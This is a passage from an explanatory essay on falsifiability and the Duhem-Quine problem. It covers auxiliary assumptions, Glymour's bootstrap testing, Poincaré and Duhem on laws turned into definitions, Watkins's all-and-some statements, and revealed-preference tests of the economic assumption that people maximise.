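Even the second step has a drawback, because other predictions usually depend on the same auxiliary assumptions. For example, an astronomer could reconcile Newton's laws with Mercury's observed orbit by giving up every assumption about what matter there is near the sun. This removes the contradiction, but the astronomer can no longer calculate the orbit of Mercury, or of any other planet that such matter might pull on. General relativity predicts Mercury's motion correctly. Both systems are consistent with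 what astronomers see, but their observations support only general relativity.

Laudan considers it reasonable to keep a theory if the reasons for it are at least as strong as the reasons for any *known* rival. By that standard, an astronomer in 1900 could reasonably keep Newton's law of gravity despite the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. That was no longer reasonable once there were stronger reasons to accept general relativity, even though the logical relation between Newton's law and Mercury's orbit had not changed.

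Laudan may be unfair to Quine, who never stated the fifth step. Laudan doubts that Quine would have accepted it, but thinks "Two Dogmas" commits Quine to it. Verhaegh reads Quine as making only the logical point in the first step and leaving the rest to maxims such as simplicity and minimal change, which Quine thought could not be reduced to a mechanical procedure. In Laudan's view, Quine's later book *Word and Object* defends only a weaker claim, that every theory probably has at least one rival that fits the evidence equally well. Even if this is true, it would not make any particular assumption safe, since the theory and its equally good rival might both exclude that assumption.

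### Testing the auxiliary separately

Scientists can test a single assumption if they can establish the auxiliary assumptions by other means. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whose argument Verhaegh discusses, gives the example of a woman who takes a pregnancy test. To conclude from the result whether she is pregnant, she has to assume that the test is reliable. But neither a positive nor a negative result gives her a reason to change her mind about its reliability. Checking that would require a different experiment, such as trying the test on many women whose pregnancies doctors have already confirmed or ruled out.

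Verhaegh replies on Quine's behalf that someone could still reject the reliability of the test without contradicting herself. This is logically possible, but Sober argues that it would be unreasonable, and Verhaegh agrees.

The separate experiment must not rely on the assumption under suspicion. Suppose the ornithologist wants to know how often the ringing records are wrong. If she counts a record as correct whenever the bird later nests at the recorded birthplace, she is using H to check an auxiliary she needs for testing H. She can avoid this problem by comparing the records with films of chicks being ringed.

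Such checks have auxiliary assumptions of their own, such as that nobody mislabelled the films, so separate testing never makes a refutation logically certain. But these assumptions are different, so a defender of H who blames the records must now find fault with the films as well. With each independent check, the defender has to assume another mistake for which there is no evidence.

### Bootstrap testing

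Scientists sometimes have to use one part of a theory to test another, which the philosopher Clark Glymour called "bootstrap" testing. In *Revisions of Bootstrap Testing*, he observes that scientists often credit or blame a fragment of a theory for a result, not the whole theory. He wanted to find the logical structure that makes this possible.

The gas law is a simple case. For a fixed amount of gas, it says that

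$$PV = kT,$$

where P is the pressure, V the volume, T the temperature above absolute zero and k a constant. Nobody can read k off an instrument. Suppose that the gas in a cylinder has a pressure of 100 kilopascals, a volume of 2.4 litres and a temperature of 300 kelvins. Then k is 100 × 2.4 / 300 = 0.8. This doesn't test the law, because any three readings would have given some value of k.

If we now compress the gas to 1.2 litres and heat it to 330 kelvins, the law with k = 0.8 predicts a pressure of 0.8 × 330 / 1.2 = 220 kilopascals. This tests the law, because the gauge might show something else. If it shows 260, k comes out at about 0.95, not the constant 0.8 that the law requires. A defender of the law can still blame the gauge or the thermometer, but not a leak, because losing gas would have lowered the pressure.

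Glymour set out the idea in his 1980 book *Theory and Evidence*. According to a review of the book, the general definition is that evidence supports a hypothesis relative to a theory if the theory and the evidence together entail an instance of the hypothesis but not of a comparable rival, and the theory alone does not entail that instance of the hypothesis. Glymour also required that the evidence could have turned out against the hypothesis, and the first set of readings could not have.

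We can test the gas law without assuming that it is true, because it entails that PV/T is the same on both occasions and we can compare the two ratios directly. This removes the circularity that may seem to arise when we use the law to calculate k and then use k to test the law. Glymour at first allowed a hypothesis to help test itself, but *Bootstrap Confirmation Made Quantitative* explains that he ruled this out after criticism.

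Whether scientists can test an assumption depends on the rest of the theory. Both Ptolemy's and Copernicus's followers believed that planets farther from the centre of motion take longer to go round it. In Copernicus's richer theory, astronomers could calculate the planets' relative distances from their observed positions, then check whether the more distant planets were slower. In Ptolemy's theory, the observed positions didn't fix these distances, so astronomers could not test the claim.

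The general definition has held up less well than the examples. Żytkow's *What Revisions Does Bootstrap Testing Need?* recounts how David Christensen constructed cases that satisfied the definition even though the evidence seemed irrelevant to the hypothesis, and how Glymour revised it in response. Scientists can clearly aim tests at particular parts of a theory, but philosophers have found it difficult to define exactly when a test does this.

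### Claims added to a successful theory

If observation tested only whole systems, and every part of a system shared equally in its successes, an unrelated claim could gain support just by being added to a successful theory. For example, the gas law combined with the claim that the moon has a copper core entails everything the gas law entails, so every gas measurement that agreed with the law would also support the claim about the moon.

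This is absurd because all the predictions follow without the added claim. The gauge would show the same pressure whatever the moon is made of. Suppose the gas law starts with a probability of 50 per cent, the copper core starts with 1 per cent, and the two are independent. The combination then has a probability of 0.5 per cent. If experiments raise the probability of the gas law to nearly 100 per cent, the combination rises to nearly 1 per cent, but the copper core stays at 1 per cent. The combination can't exceed that, because a whole is never more probable than any of its parts.

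The added claim is also safe from any failure of the gas law. If no prediction depends on an assumption, failed predictions cannot refute it and successful ones cannot support it. A top-level assumption could be in this position without anyone noticing, if people repeat it whenever they present the theory but never use it to deduce anything.

Checking whether a claim is idle takes some care, because a theory can be formulated so that an idle claim looks necessary. Suppose a theory consists of "The moon has a copper core" and "If the moon has a copper core, the gas law is true". The gas law follows from the two together but not from the second alone, so the claim about the moon seems to be needed. Comparing the theory with the gas law on its own shows that it isn't, because the gas law makes the same predictions about gases and assumes less.

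A similar comparison is central to Boge's *Rethinking Holism and Underdetermination* (2025), which applies holism to the parts of a single theory. Maxwell's equations, for example, describe how electric currents and electromagnetic fields are related, but they also involve claims about what currents and fields are. Boge argues that evidence can support such parts only by supporting the whole theory, and that even then it supports a particular part only if it supports the theory more than any rival without that part. He thinks the evidence usually supports some such rival at least as well. If so, a theory's success may leave its deepest claims about as credible as before.

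One response is that claims that survive from one theory to the next deserve more confidence. Boge answers that this treats a claim's survival as evidence for it, which goes beyond what any experiment on currents or fields shows. His conclusion depends heavily on the word "usually", which he supports partly with three case studies. When no rival does as well without the assumption, his argument gives no reason to deny the assumption some credit for the theory's success.

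## Laws that turn into definitions

Grünbaum's buttermilk example shows how someone can save a sentence by changing what its words mean. Around 1900, the French mathematician and philosopher Édouard Le Roy argued that physicists do this with their laws. If he was right, experiments cannot refute those laws, because the laws have become definitions. In *Science and Hypothesis*, Poincaré accepted a version of this argument for a few very general principles. Duhem denied that it made even those principles safe from refutation.

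### Free fall and phosphorus

According to Galileo's law, a heavy body that falls freely accelerates at a constant rate. Suppose a physicist times a falling body and finds that its acceleration is not constant. As Duhem reports the argument, Le Roy held that she would decide the body was not falling freely, rather than that the law was false, and would use the deviation to work out what was holding it back. If physicists always respond like this, "falling freely" means falling with constant acceleration, and no experiment can contradict the law.

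Le Roy treated "Phosphorus melts at 44 degrees" the same way. If chemists found a substance that melted at 50 degrees but was otherwise like phosphorus, they would give it another name, and the law would still be true. He concluded that science consists entirely of conventions, which are useful as rules for action but are not truths about the world.

Le Roy drew some of his support from Poincaré, who had written that saying the earth rotates means the same as saying that this is a useful assumption. David Stump recounts in a foreword to the 2018 translation of Poincaré's *Science and Hypothesis* that Le Roy and others used this remark to argue that everything in science is conventional. The right-wing Catholic press used it to argue that the church had not been wrong to condemn Galileo. Poincaré published a sharp reply to Le Roy in 1902.

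He replied in part by comparing science with games. The inventors of a board game could have chosen the opposite rules, and the game would have been just as good. Chemists don't have this freedom. Pouring acid on zinc produces hydrogen, and pouring distilled water on gold does not. If science gives us rules for action that work, it must also give us some knowledge of the world.

Poincaré also thought that Le Roy had misread the law about phosphorus. Chemists who state it mean that anything with the *other* properties of phosphorus melts at 44 degrees, and this could be false. Chemists had already been wrong in a similar way about didymium, which they took for a single element until they separated it into neodymium and praseodymium. If a substance with those other properties of phosphorus melted at a different temperature, giving it a new name would keep the sentence about phosphorus true,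 but the chemist who had expected it to melt at 44 degrees would still have been wrong.

### Splitting a law in two

Poincaré did think that physicists turn some laws into definitions, and he described how. They start with a law that relates two observable things, A and B, but is only approximately true. They then introduce a third thing, C, which is "more or less imaginary", and define it as whatever has exactly the lawful relation to A. This splits the law into two statements:

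- The relation between A and C is exact, because it is true by definition. Poincaré calls it a principle.
- The relation between C and B is approximate, and experiments can still correct it. It remains a law.

In the case of free fall, let A be the time since someone dropped a body and B the distance the body has actually fallen. In metres and seconds, the rough law is that B is about $4.9A^2$. Now let C be the distance that a freely falling body would have covered, and define free fall so that

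$$C = 4.9A^2$$

exactly. After two seconds, C is 19.6 metres. A steel ball the size of a golf ball will have fallen about 19.5 metres through the air by then, and a table-tennis ball only about 12. Neither ball contradicts the relation between A and C, and no other ball could.

To predict anything about real balls, however, the physicist also needs a relation between C and B. She might claim that a steel ball of this size falls short of C by less than one per cent in the first two seconds, and that any ball in a vacuum matches C. If a steel ball in a well-pumped vacuum tube fell only 15 metres in two seconds, she could say, as Le Roy expected, that it was not falling freely. But she would then have to give up the claim that balls in a vacuum fall freely, and she could no longer use Galileo's law to predict how they fall. Turning the law into a definition moves the risk of error from the claim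 that freely falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate to the claim that a particular body is falling freely.

Physicists accept this arrangement because it is convenient. The exact relation is simple and is the same for steel balls, table-tennis balls and raindrops, so physicists can study the effects of the air separately.

Poincaré's other example is about gravity. He divides the claim that the planets obey Newton's law into two:

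1. Gravitation obeys Newton's law.
2. Gravitation is the only force acting on the planets.

If the planets do not move quite as Newton's law predicts, astronomers can say that gravitation does not follow Newton's formula exactly. Or they can treat the formula as the definition of gravitation and say that some other force is also acting. In that case, no observation can contradict the claim that gravitation follows the formula, but the claim that another force is acting can still be tested.

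Once the first claim is true by definition, a failed prediction refutes the second, provided that the astronomers have the planets' masses and positions right. They learn nothing more about the planets by adopting this definition, which only settles how to describe the failure.

Poincaré, unlike Le Roy, set a limit on turning laws into definitions. However often physicists split a law, he wrote, "laws will always remain", because without a revisable relation to something observable there would be no predictions. Stump points out that, for this reason, Newton's three laws of motion cannot all be definitions, or mechanics would no longer be an empirical science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henri Poincaré* adds that physicists raise laws to principles "by decree" but not arbitrarily, since experiments gave them reasons to adopt those laws.

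### Energy in the whole universe

Poincaré's most striking case is the conservation of energy. He begins with a system in which energy has a clear meaning. A few isolated particles act on each other with forces that depend only on their positions. The sum T + U then stays constant, where T, the kinetic energy, is proportional to the squares of the speeds, and U, the potential energy, depends only on the positions. Anything calculated from T + U alone, such as its square, is also constant. But apart from changes of unit and zero point, only T + U divides into one part of each kind. Physicists therefore know which quantity to call energy, and they can measure whether it is constant.

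Electricity and heat make energy harder to define. Wilhelm Weber had proposed electrical forces that depend on speed as well as position, so the potential energy U might contain speed terms, as the kinetic energy T does. The total must also include a third part, Q, for heat, chemical energy and electrical energy. To keep the three parts distinct, Q would have to depend only on the internal state of the bodies. But the energy of charged bodies depends on their charges, their positions and, if they are moving, their speeds. The total therefore no longer divides in a single natural way, and physicists have no reason to give the name "energy" to the total rather than to its square.

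According to Poincaré, when we try to state the principle of conservation of energy for the whole universe, all that is left is "there is something which remains constant". In a deterministic universe this is true whatever the laws are. Suppose two numbers, x and y, completely describe a universe, and every second x grows by 1 and y grows by 3. Then y − 3x never changes. If y grew by 5 every second instead, y − 5x would never change. More generally, Poincaré says that if n numbers describe the state of the universe and their present values determine how they will change, then n − 1 functions of these numbers remain constant. If physicists found that the quantity they had been calling energy was changing, they could conclude that they had picked the wrong quantity, and "something remains constant" would still be true.

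He wrote that the conservation of energy does have "a perfectly clear meaning" in each particular case. The claim that a certain engine cannot deliver more energy than its fuel supplies is falsifiable, because someone could measure both amounts. The claim about the whole universe is unfalsifiable because of its logical form. Physicists use the same words for both claims, which makes it easy to defend the falsifiable one with a certainty that only the empty, unfalsifiable one has.

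### The cost of giving up a law

Duhem agreed with Le Roy about what physicists would do with an irregular fall but disagreed about why. He pointed out that in everyday speech "free fall" means falling with nothing in the way, while in mechanics it means falling with constant acceleration. Mechanics is useful only because the two meanings happen to roughly coincide.

Suppose more sensitive instruments show that the acceleration of a body varies slightly, though everyone would describe the body as falling freely. The physicist can insist that the fall was free and give up the mechanics that requires constant acceleration. Or she can keep the mechanics, say the real fall was more complicated than the theoretical one, and correct for air resistance and other obstacles.

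Like Le Roy, Duhem expected her to make the corrections. Giving up the mechanics would destroy a theory that accounts for a vast range of experimental results, while corrections sacrifice nothing and have worked so often that she can expect them to work again. But her confidence is very different from our certainty that all points on a circle are the same distance from its centre, because anyone who denies that has misunderstood the word "circle". According to Duhem, a physicist who refused to make corrections would be "awkward and ill inspired" but not illogical, and might one day found a better theory.

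This seems to be the right answer to Le Roy. His evidence was that physicists blame something else whenever a fall is irregular, but they would also do this if they regarded the law as an ordinary claim with very strong support. Similarly, an ornithologist who finds a tern on the wrong island may blame a miscopied ring number because she trusts "Every adult bird nests where it hatched" more than the records, without having made it true by definition.

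Duhem also gave a historical example of a protected principle that physicists eventually abandoned. For thousands of years, people assumed that light travels in straight lines through a uniform medium such as air. All of optics depended on this assumption, and it had practically become the definition of a straight line. Carpenters checked that a plank was straight by looking along it, and surveyors and astronomers relied on lines of sight. In the seventeenth century, Francesco Grimaldi observed diffraction, the slight spreading of light as it passes the edge of an object. Physicists at first attributed such effects to some source of error. They later grew tired of doing so, rejected the principle and gave optics a new foundation, which led to rapid progress.

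### Hypotheses that no experiment can test alone

Poincaré had another argument, which does not depend on what physicists are willing to give up. He thought comparing certain principles with experience makes no sense. According to the principle of inertia, a body that nothing acts on moves in a straight line at constant speed. But we can only observe how a body moves relative to something else. A ball rolling straight across the ground follows a curve as seen from a turning merry-go-round. If observations contradict the principle when we measure motion relative to the earth, we can restate it relative to the sun, and then relative to the stars. Duhem admitted that it is "impossible to stop this loophole".

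The loophole is narrower than he suggested. For any one body, we can always choose a point of view from which it moves in a straight line at constant speed. But if many bodies are moving without interference, the same point of view has to work for all of them, and there may not be one.

Duhem's own example is the law of multiple proportions in chemistry. Three grams of carbon combine with four grams of oxygen to form carbon monoxide, and with eight grams to form carbon dioxide, so the amounts of oxygen are in the ratio 2 to 1. As Duhem states it, the law is that such ratios are always ratios of whole numbers. If a chemist measured 2.003 instead of 2, that would still be a ratio of whole numbers, 2,003 to 1,000. Every measurement has a margin of error, and some ratio of whole numbers always lies within it, so no chemical analysis could contradict the law. Adding "approximately" makes no difference,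 because every number is approximately a ratio of whole numbers.

This argument depends on allowing whole numbers of any size. If a chemist claimed that the numbers are never greater than ten, a measured ratio of 1.63, give or take 0.01, would prove her wrong, because the nearest ratios her claim allows are 8 to 5, which is 1.6, and 5 to 3, which is about 1.67. So when the law is worded as Duhem words it, its logical form makes it immune to falsification, but a slightly more specific version is falsifiable.

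Duhem thought it would be "a serious error" to consider a hypothesis safe because it has no testable meaning alone. Physicists and chemists build theories on such hypotheses and compare those theories with experimental results. If a theory still does not fit after many corrections, they may replace all of it, including the hypothesis that "defied direct experimental refutation". The mathematician Jacques Hadamard had already made a similar argument at a congress in Paris in 1900. When Poincaré said that experiments could suggest the principles of mechanics but never overthrow them, Hadamard cited Duhem and replied that experiments can test the hypotheses of mechanics as a group.

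Duhem's history does not quite prove this point. The claim that light travels in straight lines conflicted with what Grimaldi saw, so it had testable meaning. Duhem described how the principle of inertia and the law of multiple proportions could be rejected, but he had no example of either being rejected. General relativity nearly provided one about a decade later. When physicists replaced Newton's theory, they also gave up his version of the principle of inertia, although no experiment had tested that principle alone.

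### Good sense

If logic does not tell physicists when to give up a hypothesis, they must decide on other grounds. Duhem imagined two physicists who face the same failed prediction. One keeps the fundamental hypotheses and adds corrections, and the other changes one of them. Neither can accuse the other of a logical mistake, and if both theories end up agreeing with the experiments, each physicist can logically be satisfied with the result.

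We may still think one of them has done better. Duhem thought it hasty to demolish a large and orderly theory when a small correction would be enough, and childish to keep propping up a theory that is failing everywhere when a simple and elegant one could replace it. He called the ability to judge such cases *good sense*.

Duhem's example is the nineteenth-century dispute about light. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the projectile theory by adding one hypothesis after another, while Augustin Fresnel kept producing new experiments that favoured waves. After Foucault measured the speed of light in water, Biot could still have blamed some other part of the theory without contradicting himself, but he gave up. Duhem thought Biot would have lacked good sense if he had held out longer.

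Duhem admitted that good sense is vague and that both sides in a long dispute will claim to have it. Ivanova (2010), in *Pierre Duhem’s Good Sense as a guide to Theory Choice*, describes it as an attempt at a "non rule-governed account of rationality" and examines the problems this creates. The philosopher Imre Lakatos had complained in 1970 that relying on good sense leaves a great deal to taste and fashion. Because we know how the dispute ended, we can easily say that Biot stopped at the right time, but a physicist ten years earlier could not have used Duhem's account to tell whether Biot had already added too many hypotheses.

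Duhem's moral advice was that physicists should try to behave like impartial judges, because vanity makes them too lenient with their own theories and too severe with other people's. This advice is sensible and probably shortens some disputes, but it does not help when two impartial judges disagree.

### When a principle stops yielding predictions

Poincaré gave a more definite test in *Science and Hypothesis*. Even if no experiment can contradict a principle, physicists can know that they have extended it too far when it stops being useful to them, meaning that it no longer lets them correctly predict new phenomena. In a 1904 lecture in St Louis, he again said that once a principle is no longer fertile, experiment "without contradicting it directly will nevertheless have condemned it".

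The lecture included a then-current example. Pierre Curie's measurements had shown that a small sample of radium gave off considerable heat, month after month, with no sign of decline. This seemed to contradict the conservation of energy. One proposed explanation was that unknown radiation fills all of space and passes through everything except radium, which absorbs a little of its energy and releases it as heat.

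Poincaré pointed out, with some sarcasm, how convenient this explanation was. Nobody could check it, and it would account for any future violation of the principle as easily as this one. The principle would survive but become useless. Physicists had used it to work out how much energy they could count on in a given situation, but with an unlimited and undetectable supply available, it would not rule out any amount.

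Poincaré attributed a rival explanation to the chemist William Ramsay, in which radium contains a huge but limited store of energy and slowly turns into something else as it releases that energy. By Poincaré's figures, the radium would be used up in 1,250 years. This explanation also preserves the conservation of energy, but it makes new predictions, since chemists can look for what the radium turns into. Poincaré's test therefore distinguishes between two defences of the same principle that are logically alike, and it can be applied before anyone knows which explanation is right.

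He applied the same test to Newton's law that every action has an equal and opposite reaction. Theories of electricity at the time implied that a lamp with a reflector should recoil slightly as it sends out light, before the light has struck anything. A defender of Newton could always suppose that the recoil is balanced by hidden movements of the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. But hidden movements could balance any visible motion, so they would not help anyone predict one.

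### What still divides Poincaré and Duhem

By 1904, Poincaré was describing experiments that threatened most of the great principles of physics. He imagined a critic asking how this fit with his earlier claim that experiments could no longer overturn those principles. He replied that he had been right then and was not wrong now, because defenders of the conservation of energy could always save it, as they had with the unknown radiation. He even considered a possible new mechanics in which nothing could travel faster than light.

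This reply is consistent, but it concedes most of what Duhem wanted. Both men now held that no single experiment contradicts such a principle, but that physicists may still have good reason to abandon it. Its immunity is therefore not absolute, because it depends on physicists' decision to keep the principle.

They still differed about what a principle is. Poincaré considered it a convention, and thought that asking whether a convention is true makes as little sense as asking whether the metric system is true. Duhem considered it a hypothesis like any other, which experiments test along with the rest of the theory. Their views are closer than they sound, because Duhem thought physical theories served only to represent and classify experimental laws. But Duhem's view is safer in practice, because a physicist who thinks of a principle as a convention may stop looking for evidence against it.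 Such evidence can go unused for a long time, as Grimaldi's diffraction did.

Poincaré's test for when to give up a principle improves on good sense, because anyone can ask a defender what new prediction the latest correction makes possible. It does not replace good sense altogether, because it sets no time limit and a principle can lead to new predictions in one area and none in another. In 1900, Newton's law of gravity had led only to failed searches in the case of Mercury, yet astronomers were still using it successfully to predict the paths of comets. Poincaré's wording in *Science and Hypothesis* allows for this, since he said only that experiment condemns a new extension of a principle. An astronomer could have used his test to conclude that something was wrong with how Newton's law was applied near the sun, but she would have needed judgement to decide whether to look for a different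 theory of gravity.

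## Assumptions too general for an observation to contradict

Some assumptions are immune to falsification because no observation report could contradict them. Poincaré's claim that something in the universe remains constant is one example. Newton's law of gravity was protected differently, since astronomers chose to keep it until 1915 even though Mercury's orbit didn't fit it. In *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957), the British philosopher John Watkins explained how a statement can be immune because of its logical form and still be about the world.

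### "Somewhere" and "for every"

Suppose someone says there is a mermaid in a certain lagoon. If this is true, a diver who searches the whole lagoon will find her, and a diver who searches only a random tenth of it has a one in ten chance. The chance shrinks as the region grows, and Watkins puts it at zero for the statement "A mermaid exists", which covers all of space and time. Searching the whole lagoon and finding nothing therefore refutes the claim about the lagoon, but no search could refute "A mermaid exists".

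An *all-and-some statement* says that for every thing of one kind there is some thing of another kind. "Every substance dissolves in some solvent" and "Every event has a cause" are examples. Observations can support such a statement but cannot contradict it. Suppose a chemist puts a mineral into 500 liquids and it dissolves in none of them. The claim about solvents could still be true, because a 501st liquid might dissolve it. If the mineral does dissolve in one of the liquids, she has confirmed the claim for that mineral but for no other substance.

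| Kind of statement | Example | Can observation refute it? | Can observation establish it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Something exists in a region we can search | There is a mermaid in this lagoon | Yes | Yes |
| Everything of a kind has a property | All ravens are black | Yes | No |
| Something exists somewhere | A mermaid exists | No | Yes |
| For every X there is some Y, somewhere | Every substance has a solvent | No | No |

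A statement that combines "every" and "some" can still be falsifiable. Watkins compares "Everybody has a mother" with "Everybody has a soul-mate". A person's mother is the one to whom they were once joined by an umbilical cord, so we know where to look for her. An investigator could in principle falsify the first statement by tracing someone's life back and finding that it started in a test tube, with no cord. Nobody knows where to look for a soul-mate, so failing to find one, even over a lifetime, does not contradict the second statement.

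Hempel (1958) rejected Watkins's conclusion that some claims about the world are not empirical. One of his examples was the hypothesis that every elementary particle has an antiparticle, which physicists clearly regarded as science. In *A Rejoinder to Professor Hempel's Reply*, Watkins (1958) answered that physicists had combined this hypothesis with a description of an experiment at Berkeley to predict that certain events would show up there about once an hour. This accounts for the prediction, but if the events had not shown up, physicists could have kept the general hypothesis and blamed the description of the experiment.

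### Specific versions of a general claim

"Everyone dies before the age of 150" is falsifiable, because a report of a 151-year-old would contradict it. It entails "Everyone dies at some age", which is not falsifiable, because a person who had lived a thousand years could still die later. The first statement is a *specific version* of the second, meaning a detailed claim that entails a general assumption and can be false even if the assumption is true. "Everyone dies before 120" is another specific version. It is false, because Jeanne Calment died in 1997 at the age of 122, but her age doesn't suggest that some people never die.

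Deduction protects "Everyone dies at some age" in a different way from the ornithologist's claim about birds. Her claim was a premise, whereas this one follows from more specific versions of it, so refuting a specific version never refutes the general claim.

Adding auxiliary assumptions helps less than it did with the birds. To get a prediction from "Every substance has a solvent", the chemist could add "If this mineral has a solvent, it is one of the 500 liquids on my shelf". If none of the 500 works, one of the two statements is false. But she cannot find out which by checking the statement about the shelf separately. To show that it is false, she would have to find a solvent elsewhere, which would mean that the mineral has a solvent after all. Only a theory of why things dissolve could give her a reason to believe the statement about the shelf.

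Refuting specific versions of a general claim can make the claim itself less believable. Watkins imagines a man who repeatedly fails to find a cure for a disease. If he gives up, he has in effect refuted the claim that someone could find a cure with, say, three years of hard research, but not the claim that a cure exists. Suppose he began by giving the existence of a cure a probability of 50 per cent, spread equally over five families of drugs at 10 per cent each. Ruling out four families leaves 10 per cent for a cure and the original 50 per cent for no cure, so the probability of a cure falls to 10/60, or about 17 per cent.

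If he rules out the fifth family too, the claim survives only as "Some drug that I never considered is a cure". A cautious researcher would have reserved some probability for that from the start, so her probability for the claim never reaches zero. A refutation also matters less when the version it rules out was implausible. Showing that chalk does not cure the disease changes almost nothing, because nobody expected it to.

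According to determinism, every event is fixed by some earlier state of affairs. Nobody has found anything that fixes the moment at which a radioactive atom decays, and on the usual reading of quantum mechanics nothing does. A determinist can reply that the cause is hidden. In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that if hidden causes fix the results of measurements, and no influence travels faster than light, then measurements on two distant particles can agree only up to a certain limit. Experiments have exceeded that limit. Provided that the choice of what to measure does not depend on the hidden causes, this refutes every version of determinism in which influences travel no faster than light. David Bohm's version survives because it allows distant particles to affect each other instantly. Determinism itself is therefore unrefuted, but a determinist must now accept either faster-than-light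 influences or measurement choices that depend on the hidden causes.

### Popper's metaphysical research programmes

Popper called a claim "metaphysical" if no observation could falsify it, but he did not think such claims were meaningless or useless. A *metaphysical research programme* is research guided by such a claim, which suggests problems to work on and the sort of theory to look for. Nicholas Maxwell (2005), in *Popper, Kuhn, Lakatos and Aim-Oriented Empiricism*, quotes Popper as calling these programmes "indispensable for science", although closer to myths or dreams than to science itself. Popper thought a metaphysical claim could inspire a theory but gave scientists no reason to accept or reject it.

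According to Watkins, a claim compatible with every observation can still guide research because it is incompatible with some theories. "Every substance has a solvent" is consistent with the report that a certain mineral has never dissolved, but it contradicts the hypothesis that the mineral is insoluble. A chemist who believes the claim will reject that hypothesis and try another liquid. Similarly, a seventeenth-century physicist who believed that bodies act on each other only by contact could not accept gravity across empty space as a final explanation, and had a reason to look for something that pushed the bodies together.

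Critics of Popper pointed out that "All men are mortal" is unfalsifiable and yet well supported. He thought that its support comes indirectly, from the falsifiable law that all men die before 150. A metaphysical claim without such a law behind it lacks this support. This suggests that it is reasonable to judge a research programme by how the specific versions people have drawn from it have fared.

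### Do people always maximise something?

Economists usually assume that people choose whatever they most prefer among the things they can afford, and that firms choose whatever brings the most profit. Critics have attacked this assumption of maximisation for decades. Herbert Simon argued that people "satisfice", or settle for something good enough. George Shackle argued that maximising is impossible because nobody has the knowledge it requires.

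In 1981 the economist Lawrence Boland published an article on the futility of criticising the assumption that people maximise. He restated the argument in *Principles of economics* (Boland 1992), where he says that the assumption is not true by definition and may well be false, but that no criticism of it will ever succeed. He replied to Shackle that a shopper can maximise without true knowledge, as long as she believes she knows what suits her best.

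Boland's reply to critics like Simon relied on the assumption's logical form. Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, quotes Boland's 1981 wording, "For all decision makers there is something they maximize". If an observer shows that a shopkeeper is not maximising profit, the shopkeeper may still be maximising leisure, his neighbours' good opinion, or something nobody has thought of. Boland complained that many readers thought he was defending the assumption as true, when he was only explaining why attacks on it fail. The "reward hypothesis" in AI research, that any goal can be described as maximising some reward, has a similar form.

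Mongin showed that the argument from logical form does not work. Economists make the assumption precise by saying that for every consumer there is a function V that gives each bundle of goods a number, with higher numbers for bundles the consumer likes more. Suppose a consumer strictly prefers a to b, regards b as at least as good as c, and regards c as at least as good as a. Then V would have to satisfy

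$$V(a) > V(b) \geq V(c) \geq V(a),$$

which is impossible, because V(a) would have to be greater than itself. Three choices are enough to show that no such function exists, although there are infinitely many functions to consider and nobody has examined them one by one.

Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999), in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, give a more everyday counterexample. Their example is the claim that for every person raised outside a clinic, the air they breathed as a baby contained some pollutant that makes everyone who breathes it as a baby completely bald by the age of 25. This claim has the form "for every person there is some pollutant", yet a single 26-year-old with hair who was raised outside a clinic would refute it.

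The order of "every" and "some" largely explains why observations cannot contradict such assumptions. Mongin discusses one of Simon's examples, a theory on which there is some number k such that y = kx for every pair of readings. The readings x = 1, y = 2 and x = 2, y = 5 contradict this theory, because k would have to be 2 for the first pair and 2.5 for the second. If the order is reversed, the claim becomes that for every pair of readings there is some number k such that y = kx. This fits both pairs, and any others in which x is not zero, because k can be different each time.

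Boland's sentence may mean that each person maximises one thing in all their choices, which three choices can refute, or that in each choice a person maximises something, which nothing could refute. Boland later replied that he was describing the practice of economists, who can always answer an apparent refutation by asserting that some other function exists, whether or not the original statement was falsifiable. He was right that they can do this, but after choices like the three above, no other function over the same bundles fits them, so the economist has to let the function change or describe the bundles differently.

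### A test with apples and pears

A specific version of the assumption is that a buyer's preferences never change, that she always prefers more of both goods to less, and that she buys the bundle she likes best among those she can afford. Suppose apples cost €1 each and pears €2, and she spends €5 on one apple and two pears. Next week the prices are swapped, and she spends €5 on two apples and one pear. In both weeks, the bundle she did not buy would have cost only €4.

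Write V(1, 2) for the value she puts on one apple and two pears.

- In the first week, €5 would also have bought three apples and one pear. She did not choose that, so V(1, 2) is at least V(3, 1). More is better, so V(3, 1) is greater than V(2, 1). Therefore V(1, 2) > V(2, 1).
- In the second week, €5 would also have bought one apple and three pears. By the same reasoning, V(2, 1) is at least V(1, 3), which is greater than V(1, 2). Therefore V(2, 1) > V(1, 2).

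The two results contradict each other, so no single preference of this kind fits both purchases. Economists call this a *revealed-preference* test because they infer the buyer's preferences from what she buys.

A defender can say that the shopper's tastes changed. She preferred pears in the first week and apples in the second, and both times she bought what she liked best. This keeps the claim that she always maximises something but drops the assumption that her preferences stay the same. If her tastes can change from week to week without warning, an economist who has watched her for a year still can't predict what she will buy on the next visit.

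Dasgupta and colleagues describe a subtler way to rescue maximisation. A guest at a party takes an apple from a tray of several apples, oranges and pears, but takes an orange when the tray holds several oranges and only one apple. These choices look inconsistent, but taking the last apple is rude, so one preference fits both if "an apple" and "the last apple" are different options. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that an observer who does not control the whole situation can never refute maximisation by itself, because any choice has endless features that might matter to the person.

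As they acknowledge, this is Duhem's problem again, and here the auxiliary assumption is the description of the options. The problem seems no more hopeless here than in physics. If the guest chose the orange out of politeness, the guest should take the last apple when nobody is looking, and the host can test this by leaving the guest alone with the fruit. Describing every option as unique, for example as "an apple at 8.14 on Friday", would rule out any inconsistency, but only because the guest would never face the same option twice.

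### An experiment with 1,182 people

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a large revealed-preference test on 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices. For each choice, they picked a position on a line on a graph, which determined how many points went into each of two accounts. The computer drew the lines at random, so sometimes one account could hold more points and sometimes the other. At the end, it picked one of the 25 choices and one of the two accounts, each with an equal chance, and paid the person €0.25 for every point in that account.

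One slip of the mouse can make a set of choices inconsistent, so the researchers scored how serious the inconsistencies were, with perfectly consistent choices scoring 1. The fruit buyer's choices contradict each other because she could have bought the other bundle for €4 when she spent €5. If we count a bundle as affordable only when it costs less than 80 per cent of what she spent, the contradiction disappears, so she scores 0.8.

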